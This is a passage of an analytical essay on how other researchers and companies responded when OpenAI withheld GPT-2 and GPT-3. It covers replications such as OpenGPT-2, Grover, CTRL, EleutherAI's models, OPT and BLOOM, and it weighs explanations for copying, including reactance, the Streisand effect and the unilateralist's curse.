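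Their dataset, OpenWebText, has outlasted the model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported close to 500,000 downloads a month. *AI's Robin Hood* (Brook, 2025), a profile of Gokaslan in the university's alumni magazine, puts total downloads at more than four million and says that the pair rebuilt GPT-2 "to prove a point". That fits the end of their original post's title, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too".

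### Salesforce publishes CTRL

Salesforce's model, CTRL, followed in September. It had 1.6 billion parameters and let users choose what kind of text it wrote, such as a post in the style of Reddit's forum for conspiracy theories. Some researchers had played down the danger of GPT-2 because it was hard to steer, but this argument did not apply to CTRL.

Like Zellers, the Salesforce researchers argued that defenders needed such models. They added that publishing CTRL would let others reproduce their work, and they thought voluntary restraint by scientists was not enough to govern misuse. They attached a request that nobody use CTRL to promote violence, hate or environmental destruction, among other things, but acknowledged that the request had no legal force.

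Salesforce's researchers did not contact OpenAI's policy team, but they discussed the release with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and other organisations. Solaiman and colleagues list CTRL among the cases in which members tried out processes from the Partnership's work on responsible publication. So Salesforce went through a kind of ethical review and reached a different conclusion from OpenAI's. Its researchers gave reasons for publishing CTRL, but these don't show that OpenAI's refusal prompted them to build it. Salesforce sells business software and presumably has its own uses for a text generator that customers can steer.

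### Why did Google help?

Shevlane found that Leahy and the makers of Grover, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL all used Google's cloud computing service. Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen got their computing free. The Grover team thanked a group at Google for help with computing and some cloud credits, and the Salesforce team thanked the same group for technical assistance.

Leahy theorized that somebody at the TensorFlow Research Cloud found it all "really funny" and wanted to see what would happen. Gokaslan's explanation, which Shevlane finds more convincing, is that Google was competing with NVIDIA. Programmers have to adapt the code for training a large model to a particular kind of chip. For a time it was much easier to train a model like GPT-2 on Google's TPUs than on GPUs, and Google wanted researchers to publish papers that showed this. Anyone who built on their code would then find it simplest to keep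 using TPUs, and companies would have to pay for them. NVIDIA removed much of this advantage when it published the Megatron code.

Gokaslan did not work for the company whose motives he was describing, so his account is not conclusive. But the programme's staff knew the project was sensitive. After applying through the website without success, Gokaslan and Cohen found someone at Brown who knew the head of the programme. The staff were happy to help but asked the students to release the model quietly. Leahy's announcement had drawn too much attention, and the staff did not want newspapers to report that Google was handing out "lots of dangerous compute".

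These copies may not have been purely a reaction to OpenAI, because Google helped make them possible. Leahy had a strong personal motive, but he could not have afforded the training himself and had already given up once. Google had commercial reasons to sponsor work on large models whether or not OpenAI released GPT-2. Even so, copying a famous model that nobody could download probably advertised Google's chips better than training an obscure one would have.

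### How much did a copy cost?

Gokaslan and Cohen's post originally said that they had used $500,000 worth of computing. One reader asked whether its "you can too" meant "if you have a spare $500k laying around". The students soon removed the figure because they thought it was misleading. The various cost estimates measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $500,000 | All the donated computing that Gokaslan and Cohen used, over ten training runs |
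| About $50,000 | The cloud computing needed to train OpenGPT-2 once with their code |
| About $43,000 | The donated computing that Leahy used |
| $35,000 | The largest Grover: $25,000 for two weeks of training and $10,000 for collecting data |
| Under $10,000 | Gokaslan's estimate for a single run, for someone willing to wait more than a month |
| €600–800 | What Leahy paid himself, for preparing data and running tests |

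The two largest figures are consistent, since ten runs at $50,000 each come to $500,000. Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of this money was wasted. The students tried a slightly different approach each time, and the first model turned out to be the best, but they could only know that after training the others. A newcomer in 2019 had to allow for failed runs, so replication would probably have cost them between $50,000 and $500,000, unless they were lucky or very patient. The estimate of under $10,000 assumes that the replicator already knows what works.

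A student could not have afforded most of these sums, which is why Google's sponsorship mattered. Gokaslan concluded that the barrier was too low for staged release to work well with GPT-2, and it has since almost disappeared. By June 2024, training a model of this class from scratch cost around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

### The companies that held back

Several companies that could have published a model like GPT-2 decided not to. Hugging Face, then a start-up with a conversational AI product, trained its own version shortly after OpenAI's announcement. It was publicly committed to open-source AI, but in May 2019 it said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. A member of the company told Shevlane that publishing one would have been unfair to OpenAI, because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2. The company also assumed OpenAI would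 release the model soon.

AI21, an Israeli company, announced a text generator called HAIM in August but released only a version with 345 million parameters, the same size as the largest Grover and GPT-2 models then public. It thought people were overestimating the risk of fake news and doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. It still followed OpenAI's policy for the time being, out of respect for colleagues "who have thought hard about these issues". AI21 and the Grover team both held back out of consideration for people they disagreed with. This suggests that a developer can sometimes get others to cooperate without convincing them about the risk, at least when it asks for a delay of only a few months.

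The larger companies said less. In January 2020 Google described a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on social media conversations. It said it was not releasing a demonstration because of safety and bias challenges, and that it was still deciding whether to publish the weights. Microsoft released a similar chatbot, DialoGPT, without a small piece of code needed to generate text, and warned that the model could produce offensive responses. This restriction was very mild, since one of the researchers linked to replacements for the code written by other people. Researchers from Facebook and Harvard trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters for a paper on detecting machine-written text, but did not publish the model. Facebook also kept its poker program Pluribus private. According to a press report, it feared people would use the program to cheat at online poker.

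The only explanation for two other decisions comes from Cameron at OpenAI. He said NVIDIA had kept Megatron's weights to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI's warnings, and Microsoft had withheld Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter model announced in February 2020, because of concern about the risks of generated text. Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers involved. Cameron was in touch with policy staff at other companies, including Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, so he may well have known their reasons. But he had also helped design the policy these companies appeared to be following, and had an interest in believing it worked. The companies also had commercial reasons to keep large models to themselves, which an outsider can't easily distinguish from caution.

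Cameron thought OpenAI had changed how the press treated new models. Ten years earlier, he said, a company could present any new AI system as good news. After OpenAI's long, loud warnings about the dangers, a company that published a text generator had to expect awkward questions. This would explain why large companies with reputations to protect were more cautious than two students at Brown.

Shevlane also attributes the difference to how companies work. Their researchers send papers through internal review before publication, and managers can block a release even if they rarely do. Companies also employ lawyers, press officers and policy staff whose job includes worrying about what gets released. A doctoral student he calls Campbell said a company can tell a researcher on $200,000 a year that following the norms is "the least you can do". Universities have much less control over what their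 researchers publish, and more than half of the papers at a big AI conference usually come from universities. A company can also use its review to protect its own interests. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, one of its researchers, to hold off publishing a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not meet its academic standards, but many outsiders suspected that it wanted to suppress the criticism. Gebru left the company over the dispute.

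OpenAI also tried to persuade other laboratories directly. In March 2019 it organised a dinner with the Partnership on AI, where researchers and managers disagreed about whether companies should check for possible misuse before publishing. One guest, who had recently designed the review process at a major company, wanted to explore adding such a check after the dinner. Salesforce's case shows that neither a corporate structure nor talks with the Partnership guaranteed restraint.

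Shevlane considers the staged release a partial success. He estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. Other developers contributed to that delay by holding back, but each release made holding back harder to justify. Gokaslan and Cohen used Grover's code, and the Grover team cited other public models when it released its largest model. The refusals by Google and Microsoft came after the full GPT-2 was public, so these companies were no longer waiting for OpenAI, though they may still have been following its example.

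| Who | When | Motive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | May 2019 | Fairness to OpenAI, and an expectation that it would soon release GPT-2 | Held back its larger model |
| Grover team | Late May 2019 | To study and detect fake news, and give researchers full access | Shared the largest model on request, then published it in September |
| Connor Leahy | June 2019 | Attraction of the forbidden, distrust of OpenAI, free computing | Published code and smaller models, kept the full-size one private |
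| Facebook and Harvard researchers | June 2019 | To detect machine-written text; gave no known reason for withholding | Kept the model private |
| AI21 | August 2019 | Respect for colleagues, despite disagreeing about the risk | Published only a small version |
| NVIDIA | August 2019 | To sell GPUs; according to Cameron, withheld the weights to avoid bad publicity | Published the code, kept the weights |
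| Gokaslan and Cohen | 22 August 2019 | To show that copying was easy, and give others a full-size model | Published the weights and dataset |
| Salesforce | September 2019 | Reproducibility, and tools against misuse | Published the weights |
| Microsoft | November 2019 and February 2020 | Offensive output; for Turing-NLG, according to Cameron, the risks of generated text | Released DialoGPT without some code, kept Turing-NLG's weights |
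| Google | January 2020 | Safety and bias | Did not release its chatbot |

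## Why might a restriction make people want to copy what is restricted?

The people who copied GPT-2 gave many reasons, only some of which had to do with OpenAI's refusal to release it. Outside AI, psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied several ways that restricting something can lead others to seek it out or reproduce it. Most of their evidence concerns speeches, books and websites, which cost very little to copy. Anyone who wants a withheld model has to build one, which takes weeks or months of expensive work, so an explanation of replication has to cover both why people want the model and why they take on that work.

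### Learning that it can be done

Researchers choosing a project don't know which ideas will work. When a developer announces a result, these researchers learn that at least one approach works, and roughly how well. They can drop the alternatives and make a better case to whoever pays for the computing.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) distinguishes two relevant risks. An idea hazard comes from spreading a general idea, even without detailed instructions. Merely demonstrating that something like a nuclear bomb is possible can create this risk. An attention hazard comes from pointing out a potent idea that is already public. An adversary looking for the best way to do harm has many options to search through, and a public warning can shorten the search. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 carried both risks. It showed that a larger version of a familiar design could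 write coherent articles, and it drew the attention of anyone interested in fake news to language models.

Neither risk depends on withholding, since a developer that released the weights would demonstrate the same thing. But Bostrom adds that an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and invest more in exploring it.

The evidence for this is thin. Bostrom lists possible harms and says he is not trying to determine how common or serious they are. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies the idea to AI, stating that another group is substantially more likely to produce a capability once people know it is achievable, but gives no data. The claim is most plausible where experts had doubted that a capability was achievable. It is less convincing for GPT-2, because OpenAI's staff already expected Google to build and release something similar.

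If people copy a restricted model mainly because the announcement shows them that a method works, the copiers should be capable groups that had been undecided about what to build, and they should start soon after the announcement. They would have no particular reason to publish, and may well prefer to keep their own versions private, as several companies did with GPT-2.

### Reactance

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel a threat to their freedom enter an unpleasant state, which he called reactance, and try to get the freedom back. This happens only if they already believed they were free to have or do what is being restricted. They then want it more, and may try to obtain it or defy whoever restricted it. AI researchers in 2019 were good candidates for reactance, because the norms of their field had led them to expect the weights to be released.

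The most relevant experiments are about censorship. Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975), in *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, recruited 194 psychology students at the University of North Carolina, who came in small groups expecting to hear a recorded speech. The speech argued either for keeping police off university campuses, a position most students opposed, or for mixed dormitories, which most supported. The experimenter then said he could not play the tape because an outside organisation had objected. Some students heard that the objection came from the campus YM-YWCA, which they liked, and others that it came from the John Birch Society, a far-right group they disliked. In half of these conditions, the experimenter added that the organisation had just completed a two-year study of the subject, which made it seem more expert. Control groups still expected to hear the tape.

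The students rated how much they wanted to hear the speech on a scale from 1 (very much) to 21 (very little). Those still expecting the speech on dormitories averaged 10.46. In seven of the eight censored conditions, the average was between about 4.8 and 5.9, so censorship made the students much keener to hear the speech. They also moved towards the speaker's opinion without having heard the speech. On the police question, average disagreement fell from about 16 to 11 or 12 on a similar scale.

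In the eighth condition, censorship had the opposite effect. Students who already disagreed with a speech wanted to hear it less when an organisation they liked and thought expert had blocked it, with an average of 13.86. Yet they did not rate its reason for objecting any higher than students who thought it less expert did. Worchel and colleagues infer that a censor would gain little by justifying itself, although they did not test a detailed justification.

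In an earlier experiment by Worchel and Arnold, students tended to side with a censor they liked when the experimenter overruled the censor and promised to play the tape after all. Giving people access may therefore be a better remedy, since it may remove much of the resentment even if whoever imposed the restriction hasn't changed position.

Critics of the decision to withhold GPT-2 mostly resembled the students who agreed with the censored speech. They wanted the model, so these results suggest they would have resented the refusal even from a laboratory they liked and considered expert. The theory fits less well for developers such as AI21, which doubted the risk but held back out of respect for colleagues.

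Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, note that the idea of reactance as a motive remains largely an assumption, because researchers have mostly measured it through anger and counterarguments. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, which pooled 33 studies from 2005 to 2024, found that more threatening language increased reactance only slightly, with a correlation of 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Another meta-analysis, by Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, covers 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and notes that earlier findings were inconsistent. Both analyses concern how forcefully a message tells people what to do. They don't retest Worchel's experiments, but they are a reason not to expect effects as large as his everywhere.

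The bigger problem is that his students only filled in questionnaires. Wanting to hear a tape more took no effort, whereas Leahy spent some 200 hours on his copy of GPT-2. People can also relieve reactance with much less work, by criticising whoever imposed the restriction or by encouraging others to defy it. Many researchers complained about OpenAI's decision, but we know of only a handful of groups that built anything comparable to GPT-2. The experiments make it easy to believe that the refusal made researchers angry, but they don't show that anger can sustain a project through months of failed training runs.

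Schumpe and Leander describe a related theory that people try hardest when something they value doing is difficult but feasible, and stop when it becomes impossible. On that view, reactance should produce copies mainly from people who had expected to get the model and could only just build it themselves. If the model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build, reactance should lead to complaints rather than copies. The copiers should also start quickly and publish what they make, since a private copy would not undo the restriction for anyone else. Leahy's stated motives fit this account well, though he still needed Google's computing.

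### The Streisand effect

In February 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million because his online archive of the Californian coast included a picture of her house. Before the lawsuit, the picture had been downloaded six times, twice by her lawyers. Jansen and Martin (2015), in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire*, report that people then downloaded it over 420,000 times within a month. The term "Streisand effect" now covers any attempt to suppress information that spreads it more widely.

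*Exploring the Streisand Effect*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the effect to people's interest in conflict, the signal that the information must be worth having, and people's offence at censorship. It treats conspicuous secrecy about one's own information as a separate phenomenon, "counterproductive secrecy". Withholding a model usually falls into this second category. OpenAI silenced nobody when it held back GPT-2, so the public had no underdog to support, but the decision still signalled that the model was valuable.

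A withheld model is also harder to copy than the photograph of Streisand's house, which was already on a public website for anybody to download. Nobody can download the model's unreleased weights, so publicity can produce a copy only if it reaches one of the few people able to build one, or somebody willing to pay them.

China's blocking of Instagram had unintended results that have been well measured. The government blocked the photo-sharing service on 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. To keep using it, people in mainland China needed a virtual private network (VPN), software that connects through a computer abroad. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth in the country's iPhone download rankings in a day. According to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*, members of one online forum were at one point posting several new VPN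 tutorials every minute.

Even so, Instagram lost almost half of its users in China. In a sample of posts tagged with a location, the average number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The block therefore reduced use of Instagram, the opposite of a Streisand effect. But the people who stayed now had software that also opened every other blocked site. New Twitter accounts from mainland China jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block, and censored pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia received about 160,000 extra views. Most of the newcomers to Twitter followed entertainers and athletes, and some later began discussing politics. Among the people tweeting in Chinese about the dissident Liu Xiaobo when he died in 2017, about three times as many had joined in the week after the block as normal sign-up rates would predict.

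Political scientists call this a gateway effect. It may be a better model for AI than the Streisand photograph, because people who get round one restriction often leave behind tools that work on other restrictions. For example, people have used Gokaslan and Cohen's dataset far more than their copy of GPT-2. But the gateway effect depends on habit. The Chinese users who stayed on Instagram were those who had received the most likes and comments, whereas GPT-2's critics had never had the full model. A closer parallel would be a developer suddenly withdrawing a model people already relied on.

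Most censorship doesn't backfire. Jansen and Martin write that powerful censors usually prevail, and that schools and workplaces routinely ban things without any backlash. They list hiding the censorship as one way to avoid outrage, and a developer that never mentions its model does much the same. *Exploring the Streisand Effect* points out that the same ten or so cases keep reappearing in articles about the effect, while nobody counts the successful attempts at suppression. Google receives a vast number of takedown requests, and almost none of them cause a noticeable fuss.

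Research on American book bans shows that the measured effect of a restriction depends on which cases are studied. Sabari Rajan Karmegam, who studies information systems at George Mason University, and his co-authors found that library loans of banned books rose by 12% on average compared with loans of similar books that nobody had banned. George Mason University's *Book bans are not what they seem* (2025) explains that this figure covers only the 25 most-banned titles, while schools and libraries removed more than 1,600 between 2021 and 2022. The paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Book ban sentences to ponder* (2025), adds that lesser-known authors drove the rise and that books more visible on social media after a ban gained readers. A ban that received no attention therefore probably would not have helped the book's author.

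Demand can also be low even when access is free. In a field experiment in China from 2015 to 2017, reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) found that giving people uncensored internet access did not by itself lead them to seek out sensitive information. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* summarises the implication that censorship works partly by suppressing demand for what it hides.

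National publicity may matter less for AI than publicity within the field. *Exploring the Streisand Effect* describes a diving company that sued the owners of a scuba forum over claims that its equipment was unsafe. The case never became national news, but the company's customers, who were divers, heard about it. Similarly, a dispute that only machine-learning researchers notice still reaches most of the people who could replicate a model. But their interest should peak within days and disappear once they can get the original. Tacitus observed that Romans eagerly sought the writings Nero had banned and forgot them when they became easy to obtain.

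### Needing the model for one's own work

Some people copy a thing because they have a use for it and can't get it any other way. They may ask for access first, and build their own version if the owner refuses or sets terms they can't accept. They often share the result because colleagues have the same problem. They don't have to be angry about the restriction to do any of this. Need explains sustained effort much better than reactance does, because the work is part of the copier's job.

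China's block on Instagram offers some indirect support, since the heaviest users were the most likely to get around it. It also matters how easily people can find a substitute. China had its own equivalents of Twitter and WhatsApp but no clear equivalent of Instagram, which probably made people more willing to learn how to use a VPN. Still, almost half of the users gave up Instagram rather than spend a few minutes installing an app. Replicating a model is much harder, so many researchers who want a withheld model will presumably change their project instead.

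If this mechanism is at work, specialists should make copies when they run out of alternatives, and those copies should suit their own purposes. Grover is a good example. Access should also reduce copying, as long as it allows the work people want to do. A controlled interface may satisfy someone who needs the model's answers, but it is little use to someone who has to examine or retrain the weights.

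It can be hard to tell whether a team copied a model because it was withheld. A team that needed a good text generator before GPT-2 existed would still have needed one if OpenAI had said nothing. Refusing to release a model causes the copying only when the announcement created the need, or when the team would otherwise have used the original.

### Credit and rivalry

A famous unreleased model gives ambitious researchers an unusually clear target, because its developer has already shown that it matters and published scores to compare against. Since the developer has withheld the weights, someone else can still become the first to make such a model public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, remark in passing that scientists win honours for originality and for being first. A copy is not very original, but its maker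 can still win credit for releasing the first public version.

If researchers copy restricted models to earn credit, those with little reputation should be the most eager, since a well-known laboratory gains less from repeating someone else's work. We would also expect them to work quickly, and to lose interest once another group has published a copy or the developer has released the original. Students were prominent among those who replicated GPT-2, which fits this explanation, but students also had fewer managers who could stop them.

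Companies compete for customers as well as credit, and they can compete for customers with a copy they keep private. Bostrom's earlier paper mentions that firms learn from one another by observing products, reverse-engineering them and hiring each other's staff. It also suggests that information may leak faster as a leader gets further ahead. If so, the leader's further progress would help everyone advance without lengthening its lead much. This suggestion is speculation about military technology, but it describes a way for rivals to catch up that has nothing to do with resentment.

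Restraint by one company may not make its rivals work harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between AI laboratories. In the model, when one laboratory cuts the share of its resources spent on research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. But this result applies to laboratories that slow their research. A developer that withholds a finished model may still be working on the next one as fast as it can, which would give its rivals no reason to slow down.

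### Suppliers who gain when others build

People who want to copy something often depend on someone who sells the means to do it. After the Instagram block, VPN makers gained many new users, and ChinaFile mentions a shop on the online marketplace Taobao that immediately began offering a service to people who had lost access. These suppliers didn't have to object to censorship themselves, as long as other people wanted a way around it.

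This example illustrates the idea but isn't good evidence for it, because the users already wanted Instagram and the software already existed. Suppliers can contribute more in AI. Google, for example, gave free computing to some of the people who replicated GPT-2. Where suppliers matter most, copies should appear when chip makers or cloud companies are competing for customers, and they should come from people whose work advertises the supplier's product. Suppliers would often support large models even without a restriction, so their main effect is to help people who already want to make a copy finish it.

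A developer can weaken some of these causes by keeping the model secret and others by giving people access to it. Comparing these two choices with announcing the model but withholding it helps separate reactions to the refusal from reactions to the news that the model exists.

| Cause of copying | If the developer had kept the model secret | If it had announced the model and offered access without weights | Is the copying a reaction to withholding? |
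|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that it is possible | Absent | About as strong | Mostly a reaction to the news, though secrecy can signal value |
| Reactance | Absent | Weaker, except among people who expected the weights | Yes |
| Streisand effect | Absent unless the secret comes out | Weaker, with less of a dispute to report | Yes |
| Need for the model | Present only in people who needed such a tool anyway | Weaker where the access suits their work | Yes, if they would have used the original |
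| Credit and rivalry | Rivals continue their own projects | First public weights still earn credit | Partly |
| Suppliers' interests | Suppliers still promote large models | Little change | Not in itself, but suppliers can help those who are reacting |

### The unilateralist's curse

Copies can also become public without anybody reacting to the restriction. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the reason the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and only one of them has to take it. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, where there were virtually none. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, thought that a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two. The rabbits spread and destroyed large areas of farmland, despite everyone else's caution.

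Suppose ten groups can build a copy of a withheld model, and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing it. The chance that none publishes is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one does is about 65%. With twenty such groups, it rises to about 88%. To bring it down to 10% with ten groups, each group's chance would have to be only about 1%. In general, if there are *N* groups and each publishes with probability *p*, the chance of at least one publication is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

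Bostrom and colleagues derive each agent's probability of acting from honest mistakes. Each agent wants to act only if the action would benefit everyone, but estimates the benefit with some random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action to be good. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. The most optimistic agent's estimate determines whether the action happens, even though no agent in the model is selfish, angry or biased towards acting.

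*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the result depends on the agents being naive, with each acting on its own estimate without asking why the others have held back. Sensible agents would realise that their decision matters only if everyone else has decided against acting, so they would demand stronger evidence. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues with the same size of error, each of two agents should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1.

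Real people seem to fall in between. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, elected policymakers and doctors. Participants generally acted alone too often. But they disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them less prone to this when only a few people could act and knew the stakes were high. Leahy's reluctance to become famous as the first person to break a norm looks similar.

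Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for example by holding a vote or imagining how one would go. They acknowledge the serious objection that much of what we now regard as progress came from people who defied their peers. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Someone who publishes a copy of a withheld model may see themselves as being like Ellsberg. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may just be easier to remember than harmful ones.

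The calculation also assumes that groups decide independently, but they talk to each other, and one publication can make the next seem more acceptable, as happened with Grover. Even so, the curse predicts that copies will become more likely as falling costs allow more groups to build one, whatever the original developer announced. It also predicts that the group that publishes will be unusually unconcerned about the risk, so its motives are a poor guide to how the rest of the field reacted.

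This makes provocation hard to detect. If an announced refusal annoyed all ten groups enough to raise each one's chance of publishing from 10% to 15%, the chance of at least one public copy would rise from 65% to 80%. A copy would be only about 1.2 times as likely with the provocation as without it, so seeing one would be very weak evidence that the refusal had provoked anyone.

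## Did the closing of GPT-3 create the open-model movement?

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, about six months after releasing the full GPT-2. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. This time OpenAI withheld the weights, even for the smaller versions, along with the training code and the dataset. It published a paper describing the network and its training settings, and from June approved users could query the model through an interface.

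OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of releasing its weights. First, the sales would help pay for its research. Second, models of this size were so expensive to run that few organisations apart from large companies could have used the weights. Third, OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the interface. The first reason was openly commercial, whereas critics of the GPT-2 decision had had to guess at such a motive. In September 2020 OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

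GPT-3 was also much harder to copy. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier studied how GPT-3 and eight similar models came about. He estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million (90% confidence interval $5 million to $33 million). For the whole project, including trial and error, he estimates $49 million (90% confidence interval $15 million to $130 million). Estimates for a single training run of GPT-2 range from $25,000 to $250,000.

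### A joke that found a sponsor

EleutherAI, the group that first set out to copy GPT-3, began as a joke in July 2020. Connor Leahy, who had kept his own copy of GPT-2 private a year earlier, suggested in an online chat that somebody should replicate GPT-3, and another member replied "this but unironically". In a light-hearted account of its first year, EleutherAI says the founders didn't expect to get very far but had nothing better to do at the height of the pandemic.

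Later accounts give more serious reasons. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, write that members wanted the public to be able to use and study such a model, so that its dangers would not be "hidden behind closed doors". Stella Biderman, one of the group's leaders, went further in a statement to the US Senate, saying that the founders felt the non-release of GPT-3 had stifled research and trained their own models to solve that problem. Organisations tend to tidy up accounts of their origins, particularly when addressing legislators, and boredom and curiosity probably mattered more at the start than these accounts suggest. But the grievance was real. One contributor recalled being "one of the salty people" still waiting for access to GPT-3 when he heard about the project, and the group named itself after the Greek word for liberty within weeks of starting.

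The volunteers were short of computing power. Leahy still had free use of Google's TPUs from his GPT-2 project, but according to VentureBeat the group concluded that training a model like GPT-3 on them would take at least two years. Around the end of 2020, CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out its hardware, offered free GPUs. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, try to make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. Like Google with the GPT-2 copies, CoreWeave had its own reasons to help. Biderman told members that the company was excited about open-source code and "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, adds that CoreWeave wanted somebody to test its new hardware and show it what training a large model required.

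OpenAI had said little about GPT-3's training data, so EleutherAI's members spent months assembling the Pile, more than 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. While they waited for CoreWeave's hardware, which a worldwide GPU shortage delayed, they trained smaller models on Google's TPUs. Members kept the two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, on their hard drives for months because they didn't think people would care about them. EleutherAI published them in March 2021, and people soon downloaded them more than 100,000 times. It then released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in June and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022.

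GPT-NeoX-20B was the closest EleutherAI came to GPT-3. The group had hoped to publish a comparable model as early as August 2021. GPT-NeoX-20B came out six months later, with about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters and a sixth of its training computation, and Cottier counts it as an unsuccessful attempt to replicate GPT-3. EleutherAI's account of its second year describes two weeks struggling to set up CoreWeave's machines, followed by a training run that crashed more than once because the group forgot to clear the disk. EleutherAI had motivation, talent and a sponsor, but after 19 months it still had a much smaller model than GPT-3, whereas two students had copied GPT-2 in about six months.

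### Why Leahy now favoured release

In 2019 Leahy had withheld his copy of GPT-2 because he didn't want to damage a new norm of caution. Two years later his group, EleutherAI, favored releasing a large model. Its *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that OpenAI had done over 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. It says that several well-funded developers had already built large models, and that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would cause almost all the harm and could pay for their own model. A public copy would therefore mostly help people with few resources, including safety researchers who needed the weights to study how a model works internally.

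EleutherAI would not release an unprecedented model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. But GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the group thought a copy of it was safe enough to release.

The point about well-funded adversaries seems largely right. But EleutherAI also argued that if volunteers with donated computing could build such a model, just about anyone could, and the volunteers then failed to build one. The essay also doesn't really answer the argument about researchers' habits that had persuaded Leahy in 2019. Leahy soon moved on, launching an AI safety company called Conjecture in March 2022. EleutherAI joked that he could legally force employees there not to share hazardous information.

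Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) were blunter in *GPT-NeoX-20B*. They observed that people who opposed releasing large models wanted to stop others from using them but never proposed to give them up themselves, and they did not think anyone should take this position seriously. They thought companies and governments were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm. Their argument shows some resentment, but most of it is practical. They list papers on the flaws and ethics of language models that other researchers could write only because somebody had released a model.

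### Meta copies GPT-3, and France lends a supercomputer

In May 2022, Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) announced a model as large as GPT-3, a size EleutherAI had not reached. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, call replicating GPT-3 their primary goal. They complain that restricted access had hindered research on bias, toxicity and reliability, and argue that the whole research community should decide what counts as harm, which it can do only if it can study the models. They also hoped to spare others the energy needed to repeat the work. The training, on 992 GPUs, was difficult even for Meta, because hardware failures forced the team to restart it by hand at least 35 times in two months.

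Anyone could download the versions of Meta's OPT with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply for the largest, OPT-175B, and its licence ruled out commercial use. Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) reports that by late July the company had received over 4,500 requests and granted access to 668 organisations. The most direct reply to OpenAI's restriction was therefore another restricted release, though a much more generous one. The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* pointed out that Meta stood to gain from publishing, because it would speed up scientific progress and make a good impression on young AI scientists, who were in short supply.

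BigScience, a project led by Hugging Face, released BLOOM in July 2022. The model had 176 billion parameters, and anyone who accepted its licence could download it. Hugging Face had withheld its own large copy of GPT-2 in 2019. Its *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) explained that only a few industrial laboratories had full access to large models and that BLOOM would "change this status quo". *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, from the French national research organisation CNRS, also presented BLOOM as an alternative to black boxes.

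It is less clear that the project began as a reaction to GPT-3's closing. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), it grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the bodies that build and run Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. They discussed what a machine with nearly 2,700 GPUs could offer AI research, and quickly settled on a very large language model. Akiki and colleagues say the problem they identified with existing models was that they were trained privately, with no outside oversight. French research agencies then gave the project computing worth about €3 million. BLOOM writes in 46 human languages, and for almost all of them it was the first model of its size. OpenAI could not have met the need for large models in those languages by publishing GPT-3, so a project of this kind might well have gone ahead anyway.

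### What took two years?

Cottier saw EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience as examples of reactive diffusion, in which some developers close their models and others build open ones in explicit response. The response was slow. OPT appeared 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, and BLOOM about two months after OPT. Cottier counted OPT as equal to GPT-3 because it was only about 2% less accurate on 14 shared tests, which just met his threshold. He later acknowledged that both OPT and BLOOM were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall, so an equally good open model took even longer to appear.

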